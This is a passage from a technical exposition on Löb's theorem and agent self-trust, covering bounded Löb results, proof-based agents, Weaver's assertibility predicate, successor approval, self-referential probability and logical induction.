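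3. T can carry out this argument, so it proves □⟨g(k)⟩ψ[k] → □⟨k⟩p[k] for all large k.
4. By the supposition about trust, T proves □⟨g(k)⟩ψ[k] → p[k] for all large k. By the choice of ψ, this amounts to ψ[k].
5. T now has one general proof of ψ[k] for all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k symbols, so for large k the result fits within g(k). T can prove this too.
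6. From lines 4 and 5, T proves p[k] for all large k.

The parameter k is essential because the general proof in line 5 has a fixed length while the limit rises with k, so the proof fits whenever k is large enough. The theorem guarantees nothing for values of k below k̂.

Let p[k] be the statement "the even number 2k + 2 is the sum of two primes". An agent might want to prove that, for every large k, any proof it finds of p[k] with at most k symbols is right. By the theorem in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), it can do so only if it can already prove that all sufficiently large even numbers are sums of two primes. Critch notes that the result applies to theorem provers and to software that verifies other software.

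A limited agent can still trust its proofs up to one fixed length at a time. For any particular m and φ, T proves □⟨m⟩φ → φ, for the same reason that it can trust any single proof. But it lacks a general proof that covers all lengths.

The theorem also has unexpected consequences. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes a program that reads another program's source code and looks for a proof, of at most k symbols, that the other will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. When k is large, two copies of this program cooperate with each other. Most computer science graduate students guess that both will defect, usually because they expect each search to depend circularly on the other. To see why they cooperate, let p[k] be "the program cooperates with its copy". The program's design guarantees □⟨k⟩p[k] → p[k], so by the theorem,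 for large k there is a proof of p[k], which the program finds.

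## Agents that act only on what they have proved

The program that cooperates once it finds a proof belongs to a wider class of agents that take an action only after proving a sentence that permits it. The designers choose these sentences, which seems to make such an agent easy to control, but a problem arises when the agent learns that a proof exists without having the proof itself.

### Knowing that there is a proof

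Suppose a machine's theory T is sound and contains PA, and the machine may switch on a pump once it has proved a certain sentence φ. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) describes four situations in which the machine seems to have every reason to go ahead but can't. He adapted most of them from a 2013 manuscript by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

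In the simplest case, the machine builds a helper that has the same axioms and rules and reports what it proves. When the helper reports that it has proved φ, the machine concludes that φ is provable (□φ), because it knows how the helper works. To get from □φ to φ, it needs □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it can prove this only if it can prove φ anyway. It therefore has to ask for the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows that every line will pass.

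The same thing can happen without a helper. The machine may find a short argument that a certain program would print a proof of φ, even though that proof is too long for anything to print. The machine then knows that φ is provable in principle, but it is still not allowed to switch on the pump because it has not proved φ.

Designers can deal with both situations by letting □φ count as permission too, along with □□φ and so on. This doesn't help if the machine needs to prove a general claim, ∀xA(x). As Goodstein's theorem showed, the machine may be able to prove that it has a proof of every instance and still be unable to prove the claim itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some better theory would always allow the step from having a proof of every instance to the general claim. Weaver shows that no consistent theory does if it includes PA and its axioms can be listed mechanically.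 Let T be such a theory, and let A(x) be "x does not code a proof of 0 = S0 in T". As we saw with selector proofs, T proves that it has a proof of every instance, so if T allowed the step, it would prove Con(T).

In the last situation, the machine proves the disjunction φ ∨ □φ. Either half would be enough to permit it to act, but it may be unable to prove either half. For example, let φ be Con(T). An inconsistent T would prove everything, including Con(T), so T proves "T is consistent, or T proves that it is". If T is sound, it proves neither half.

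A cruder rule that let the machine ignore boxes wherever they occur would lead it to false conclusions. PA proves □Con(PA) → □⊥, and deleting both boxes leaves Con(PA) → ⊥, which is false.

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver's own solution adds a new predicate to T. Here Wφ means that φ is assertible, in the sense that there is a perfect rational justification, or warrant, for asserting it. Unlike □φ, this doesn't refer to derivations in any particular theory. The main axioms are:

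- φ → Wφ
- W(φ → ψ) → (Wφ → Wψ)
- W(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ (Wφ ∨ Wψ), and the same for ∧
- W(∀xA(x)) ↔ ∀xW(A(x))

Weaver justifies the first axiom by requiring that any proof be recognisable as a proof, so a proof of φ also yields a proof that φ is provable. He leaves out the converse, Wφ → φ, because adopting it would mean accepting all proofs at once, including proofs that use the principle itself. He also uses intuitionistic logic, so he does not assume "ψ or not ψ" when ψ contains W.

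These restrictions keep the liar sentence harmless. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬WL:

1. Suppose L. Then ¬WL, by the choice of L.
2. The first axiom also gives WL, which is a contradiction.
3. So ¬L, and by the first axiom W¬L.
4. By the second axiom, if L were assertible too, then ⊥ would be assertible: WL → W⊥.

The system does not prove a contradiction (⊥). Adding Wφ → φ would make it prove one, and adding "ψ or not ψ" for every sentence ψ would make it prove W⊥.

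Let T_W be T with this predicate, its axioms, induction for formulas that contain W, and one more axiom saying that all of these axioms are assertible. T_W proves that all its own theorems are assertible. The proof is by induction on the lines of a derivation. The axioms are assertible, and by the second axiom above, any sentence that follows from assertible sentences by modus ponens is also assertible.

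T_W also proves W(Con(T_W)). It proves that, for each x, "x does not code a contradiction in T_W" is provable in T_W and therefore assertible. Since W holds of a universal sentence whenever it holds of every instance, Con(T_W) is assertible as well. An agent with selector proofs could not take this last step.

Weaver then adds the rule that whenever φ permits an action, so does Wφ. This settles all four cases. □φ implies Wφ, a proof that every instance has a proof gives W(∀xA(x)), and φ ∨ □φ gives Wφ ∨ Wφ, which is just Wφ. The troublesome theorem □Con(PA) → □⊥ does not become W(Con(PA) → ⊥), because a proof of Wφ → Wψ doesn't in general give a proof of W(φ → ψ).

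To show that the rule is safe, Weaver proves that if T is sound and φ is a false sentence of arithmetic, then T_W does not prove φ, Wφ, WWφ or any longer sentence of this kind. The proof labels sentences false in stages, starting with the false sentences of arithmetic and labelling Wφ one stage after φ. It never labels an axiom false, and modus ponens never leads from unlabelled sentences to a labelled one.

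Consistency would not be enough. Weaver considers U, the consistent theory PA + ¬Con(PA). When we add the predicate W to U, the new system proves that it has a proof of 0 = S0, and so it proves W(0 = S0). Since 0 = S0 → φ is a theorem, and so assertible, for every φ, the system also proves Wφ for every φ. Weaver's rule then lets the machine take every action that any sentence could permit. Without the rule, it would have acted only on the theorems of U.

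The agent also cannot go from W(Con(T_W)) to Con(T_W). It cannot even add ¬W⊥, "no absurdity is assertible", to its axioms without contradiction. By line 4 of the liar argument, ¬W⊥ implies ¬WL, which is L, and line 3 refutes L. So the machine never proves that assertible sentences are true. It acts on Wφ because its designers believe that T is sound.

### Approving a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were mainly interested in an agent that builds another agent and lets it act, or that rewrites its own program, which is much the same. *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 project description, treats this as part of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another.

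An agent would gain little from building a successor whose every action it could predict. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff the requirement that an agent be able to approve a successor on general grounds, without knowing what the successor will do. They call this the Vingean principle.

Let G be the goal. The first agent's theory is T and the successor's is T′, and each takes an action b only after proving b → G. The first agent reasons as follows:

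1. The successor will take some action b.
2. It will do so only if T′ proves b → G.
3. So b → G is true.
4. So the successor will achieve G.

Line 3 needs the reflection principle "if T′ proves b → G, then b → G" for every action b the successor might take. If T′ is the same as T or stronger, then by Löb's theorem the agent has this principle only for actions that it can already prove will work. If T proves the reflection principle for every sentence of T′, it also proves Con(T′), so T′ has to be weaker than T in consistency strength.

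An agent whose theory is PA with three layers of reflection principles can therefore approve a successor with two layers. That successor can approve one with a single layer, which can approve one with plain PA. Later agents have smaller and smaller parts of PA. An agent that starts with infinitely many layers, one for each finite number, can give its successor any finite number of layers. As in the coin game, the layers still run out, though nobody can say in advance how many generations there will be.

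Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this. As Weaver describes them, both produce an endless series of agents, each of which can justify activating the next, while no agent's theory falls below a level fixed at the start.

It may seem impossible for such a series to exist, but the following one does the job when b → G is a Π1 sentence, for instance "if the successor does b, this file will never disappear". For such goals the agent needs only Con(T′), because every Π1 theorem of a consistent theory is true. Recall that PA₁ is PA + Con(PA), PA₂ is PA₁ + Con(PA₁), and so on. Let T_n be PA plus this axiom:

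If k is the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF, and k > n, then PA_(k−n) is consistent.

If ZF is consistent, no such k exists and the axiom is trivially true. T_n can nevertheless use it to prove that T_(n+1) is consistent:

1. Suppose that ZF is consistent. ZF proves all the axioms of T_(n+1), so T_(n+1) is consistent.
2. Suppose instead that k is the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF. By checking the numbers up to n + 1, T_n proves that k is larger than all of them.
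3. T_(n+1) can check k by calculation, so its own axiom gives it Con(PA_(k−n−1)). This makes it equivalent to PA_(k−n).
4. The axiom of T_n states that PA_(k−n) is consistent.

So each agent can approve the next, and they all have at least the axioms of PA. But no agent in the series can prove that the series continues forever. If ZF had a contradiction coded by k, T_k would be plain PA and an agent using it could not approve another with the same theory. Proving that every step works would amount to proving that ZF is consistent if PA is, which is impossible even in ZF.

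Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered their constructions as only a partial answer to the problem. Weaver calls them clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable. His own solution, which also has it, adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the infinite list of axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. No ordinary natural numbers satisfy all of these axioms, but every finite part of the list is consistent, so the whole list is too.

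The first agent may act once it proves that its action leads to WW…WG, with κ₁ copies of W ("it is assertible that"). Its successor needs κ₂ copies. The first agent knows that whatever its successor proves is assertible. This adds one W to the successor's κ₂, giving the κ₁ copies the first agent needs. Every agent has the same theory, and each approves the next. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. The agents prove something much weaker than G itself, since none of them can remove even one W.

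There are also simpler solutions. Weaver notes that the first agent could let its successor prove theorems but not act, which makes the successor equivalent to the helper in the first example. Designers who trust T could also program the agent to approve any successor that acts only on proofs in T. This approach is as reliable as T, but it rules out successors with new axioms, even when those axioms are an improvement.

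### An agent that cannot predict its own choice

The agents in these examples would do better if they could prove more about themselves, but an agent can also do worse because it can prove too much. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives an example in which an agent may take either a prize of 5 or a prize of 10. For each prize, the agent tries values of u in a fixed order until it finds a proof in T of "if I take this prize, I get u". It then takes the prize with the higher u. To keep the example simple, the agent has an oracle that tells it whether any given sentence has a proof in T, so it never has to search for ever.

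The danger is that "if … then" is true in classical logic whenever its condition is false. If T proves that the agent won't take the 10, it also proves "if I take the 10, I get 0". Suppose that the agent tries u = 5 first for the smaller prize and u = 0 first for the larger one, and that T proves this about it. Then:

1. Suppose T proves that the agent takes the 5.
2. Then T proves that it doesn't take the 10, and so proves "if I take the 10, I get 0".
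3. The agent finds this sentence before any other about the 10. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.
4. T can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves that the agent takes the 5, then the agent takes the 5".
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves that the agent takes the 5.

If T is sound, the agent takes the 5. Every sentence it relied on is true, including "if I take the 10, I get 0", which is true only because the agent does not take the 10.

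In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) prevents this with a rule that Vladimir Nesov proposed. Before doing anything else, the agent checks, for each possible action, whether T proves that the agent will not take it. If the agent finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately. People who work on these agents call this "playing chicken with the universe".

If T is sound, the agent never finds a proof that it won't take some action, because it would then take that action and make a theorem of T false. T therefore proves only one outcome for each prize. If T proved both that taking the 10 yields 10 and that taking the 10 yields 0, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. So the agent compares 5 with 10 and takes the 10.

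The agent can't prove that it will take the 10. If it proved that, it could also prove that it doesn't take the 5, and by the rule it would then take the 5. An outside system that assumes T is sound can prove, by the argument just given, that the agent takes the 10.

An even weaker assumption is enough when there are only two actions, as the discussion under Slepnev's post shows. Suppose T proves that the agent won't take the first action it checks. Then the agent takes it, and T can prove that too, so T is inconsistent. Suppose instead that T proves that the agent won't take the second action. T also proves that, given this proof, the agent takes the second action unless it already has a proof that it won't take the first. So T proves that there is a proof that the agent won't take the first action, and hence, by the first case, that T itself is inconsistent. If T + Con(T) is consistent,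 neither case can happen. When T is PA, the consistency of T + Con(T) is the axiom that PA₂ adds to PA₁, so PA₂ proves that the agent takes the 10.

The agent needs more than a consistent theory. If its theory is U, it proves that U proves everything, including that the agent won't take the first action it checks. From this it concludes that it will take the first action, and so won't take the second. Because U is in fact consistent, the agent finds no proof that it won't take the first action. It does find the proof that it won't take the second, so it takes the second, whatever the prizes are worth.

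Benson-Tilsen shows that an agent of this kind that knows its search order can guarantee the best result, whatever the prizes are, only by playing chicken or by searching in an order that has the same effect. Benson-Tilsen is still unhappy with the rule because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule.

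### Certainty about one's own probabilities

All these agents either have a proof or have nothing. One might hope that an agent with degrees of belief could trust itself to some extent without running into Löb's theorem. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász considered an agent that assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, in a language that also has a symbol for P itself. They asked whether the agent could know its own probabilities. Their condition is that for every φ and all fractions a and b:

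if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

The agent is thus certain of its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not of their exact values. This small gap is enough to avoid paradox. Let M be a sentence equivalent to "my probability for M is below 1/2":

1. Suppose that P(M) is below 1/2. Then the agent is certain that it is, so it is certain of M, and P(M) is 1.
2. Suppose that P(M) is above 1/2. Then the agent is certain of that, so it is certain that M is false, and P(M) is 0.
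3. Both suppositions fail, so P(M) is exactly 1/2.

The agent is certain that P(M) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it cannot tell whether P(M) is above or below 1/2. It assigns probability 1/2 to P(M) being slightly below 1/2. If the agent knew the exact value, it would know that M is false, and the paradox would return.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which held the workshop where this work began, called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes it as apparently the first definition of truth expressive enough for an agent's reasoning about itself. P gives M the value 1/2, so it is not a truth predicate in Tarski's sense, but it comes as close to describing itself as M allows. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges that the proof shows that such a P should exist, but not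 how to compute it.

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* argues for a different formulation of the condition, one that expresses self-reference through a truth predicate. The principle then becomes roughly "if it is true that my probability for φ is at least a, then I am certain that this is true".

An agent that uses the probabilities defined by Christiano and his colleagues still has difficulty reasoning about its own choices. If it is certain it won't take an action, it has trouble working out what would happen if it did, because it has to condition on an event it gives probability 0. Benson-Tilsen points out that if the agent plays chicken, immediately taking any action with probability 0, the action's probability may become only infinitely small.

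### Beliefs as market prices

P is also logically omniscient. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the axioms of arithmetic imply that it is, so an agent whose probabilities obey the usual laws must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues use this example in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) to introduce a method for assigning probabilities to sentences before proving or refuting them. They had described the method in full in *Logical Induction* (2016).

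Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. On day n, the agent will buy or sell a share in φ at the price P_n(φ), and the share is worth 1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover works through the consequences of T. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day based on the prices, and its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. A trader exploits the agent if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it. They report that for every such theorem prover, some computable procedure sets prices that no trader exploits.

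This condition has many consequences, because some trader can exploit any pattern that the prices don't reflect. For example, the price of each sentence converges over time. If it kept rising and falling substantially, a trader could keep buying shares when the price was low and selling them when it was high. The agent also learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that some very remote digit of π is a 7, if no quick method predicts the digit better. Once the agent has had time to calculate the digit, the probability goes to 0 or 1.

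A logical inductor comes to trust the consistency of its theory in the following sense. Choose any computable function f, however fast it grows, and recall that Con(T, f(n)) covers only proofs of up to f(n) symbols. If T is consistent, then as n increases,

P_n(Con(T, f(n))) approaches 1

On day n the agent may be far from able to check all proofs with f(n) symbols, yet it is almost certain that none of them ends in a contradiction. If the prices of the sentences expressing this stayed low, a trader could keep buying shares in them, and each share would eventually pay 1, because each sentence is a theorem of T. If ZF is consistent, an agent whose theory is PA becomes almost certain in the same way that no ZF proof with f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction, although it can't prove Con(ZF) or even Con(PA).

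An agent can become confident in these bounded statements without coming to believe Con(T). Garrabrant and colleagues state that a logical inductor's price for a sentence converges to 1 only if T proves the sentence, and to 0 only if T refutes it. PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), so an agent whose theory is PA remains uncertain of it for ever. An agent whose theory is U becomes almost certain of each Con(U, f(n)) in turn, while its probability for Con(U) goes to 0. If T is inconsistent, the theorem gives no guarantee. The agent trusts the bounded statements much as a mathematician trusts an axiom system in which nobody has yet found a contradiction.

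A logical inductor also trusts its own later beliefs. Roughly, if the agent on day n supposes that its probability for φ on a later day f(n) will be above p, it then gives φ a probability of at least p. This is true only up to an error that disappears as n grows, and the cutoff at p has to be slightly blurred. The weight that the agent gives to the supposition rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later probability goes from p to slightly more than p, instead of jumping at p.

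The blur is there for the same reason as the small gap in the 2013 condition. Let φ be "on day f(n), my probability for φ will be below 1/2". Without the blur, an agent that supposed this later probability will be 1/2 or more would have to conclude that φ is false, so it would give φ probability 0 instead of 1/2. With the blur, the principle applies even to sentences like φ.

This is much closer to self-trust than an agent that relies only on proofs can get. A logical inductor accepts a version of "if I become confident of φ, then φ is probably true" for all the sentences it considers, not only those it can already prove. But the guarantees apply only in the long run. They put no limit on how long the agent must think before its probabilities are reliable, and its early ones can be almost anything. Garrabrant and colleagues add that its way of revising beliefs is not very transparent. A logical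 inductor also only forms beliefs, so an agent that uses one needs something else to determine how it acts on them.

### When an agent would leave itself alone

Demski and colleagues return to the question of successors, asking when an agent that chooses by expected value instead of proof would not want to change its later self. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means doing whatever they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would be in.

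In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan, with a response to every possible observation. If a plan's expected value depends only on how the agent behaves, then changing itself in order to do something is worth no more than just doing it, so the agent never strictly prefers a plan in which it changes itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once and never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee.

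A second version chooses each response separately, which is more realistic but can lead to a worse result. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now, and it would do better to change itself into an agent that chooses a complete plan. A theorem about this version has to exclude such cases. Demski and colleagues first do this by assuming that if a plan is at least as good as the agent's own, each part of it also looks at least as good when considered alone, but they call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

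Their main theorem replaces it with five narrower assumptions:

- Each change that the agent can make to itself affects its response to only one observation, and can't force it to make further changes.
- Making such a change is worth exactly as much as outwardly doing the same thing while already having the new response.
- The agent knows that it will choose its later action by the same rule.
- It is certain that the later action that looks best by itself will also be the best one to combine with its best present action.
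- If it supposes that its later action will be the best one, without knowing which that is, it expects at least as much as from the best combination it could name now.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to change itself:

1. Changing itself is worth as much as some present action combined with a fixed later one.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and a later one.
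3. By the last assumption, the agent expects at least as much if it chooses a present action and supposes that its later self will do whatever is best.
4. By the third and fourth assumptions, it already expects its later self to do that. So some ordinary action is worth at least as much as the change.

The agent reaches this conclusion without knowing what it will do later, as the Vingean principle requires. The theorem does not show that the agent would refuse to change itself, since it may be indifferent.

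The proof depends mostly on the last assumption, which Demski and colleagues concede is very strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up, allows the agent to be wrong about this by some amount ε. The error does not grow in the proof, so the agent rates no change to itself as more than ε better than staying as it is. For the agent to become stable as it learns, ε has to shrink to zero for all the changes it could make.

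The proof also assumes that the agent can form expectations about its own expectations. The framework of Christiano and his colleagues would allow this but is not feasible to compute. Logical induction is computable, but Demski and colleagues give two reasons why it does not yet fit the proof. Updateless decision theory relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's are close to arbitrary. A plan would also have to cover every belief state the agent might reach, and a sentence fully describing such a state is much longer than any the agent has so far given a probability. The online index *Tiling Agents* lists a 2018 essay called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". Demski and colleagues outline a modified form of logical induction, due to Sam Eisenstat, that extends the agent's probabilities to these longer sentences. They conjecture that with some further conditions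 it will support a better theorem, but they have not proved one.
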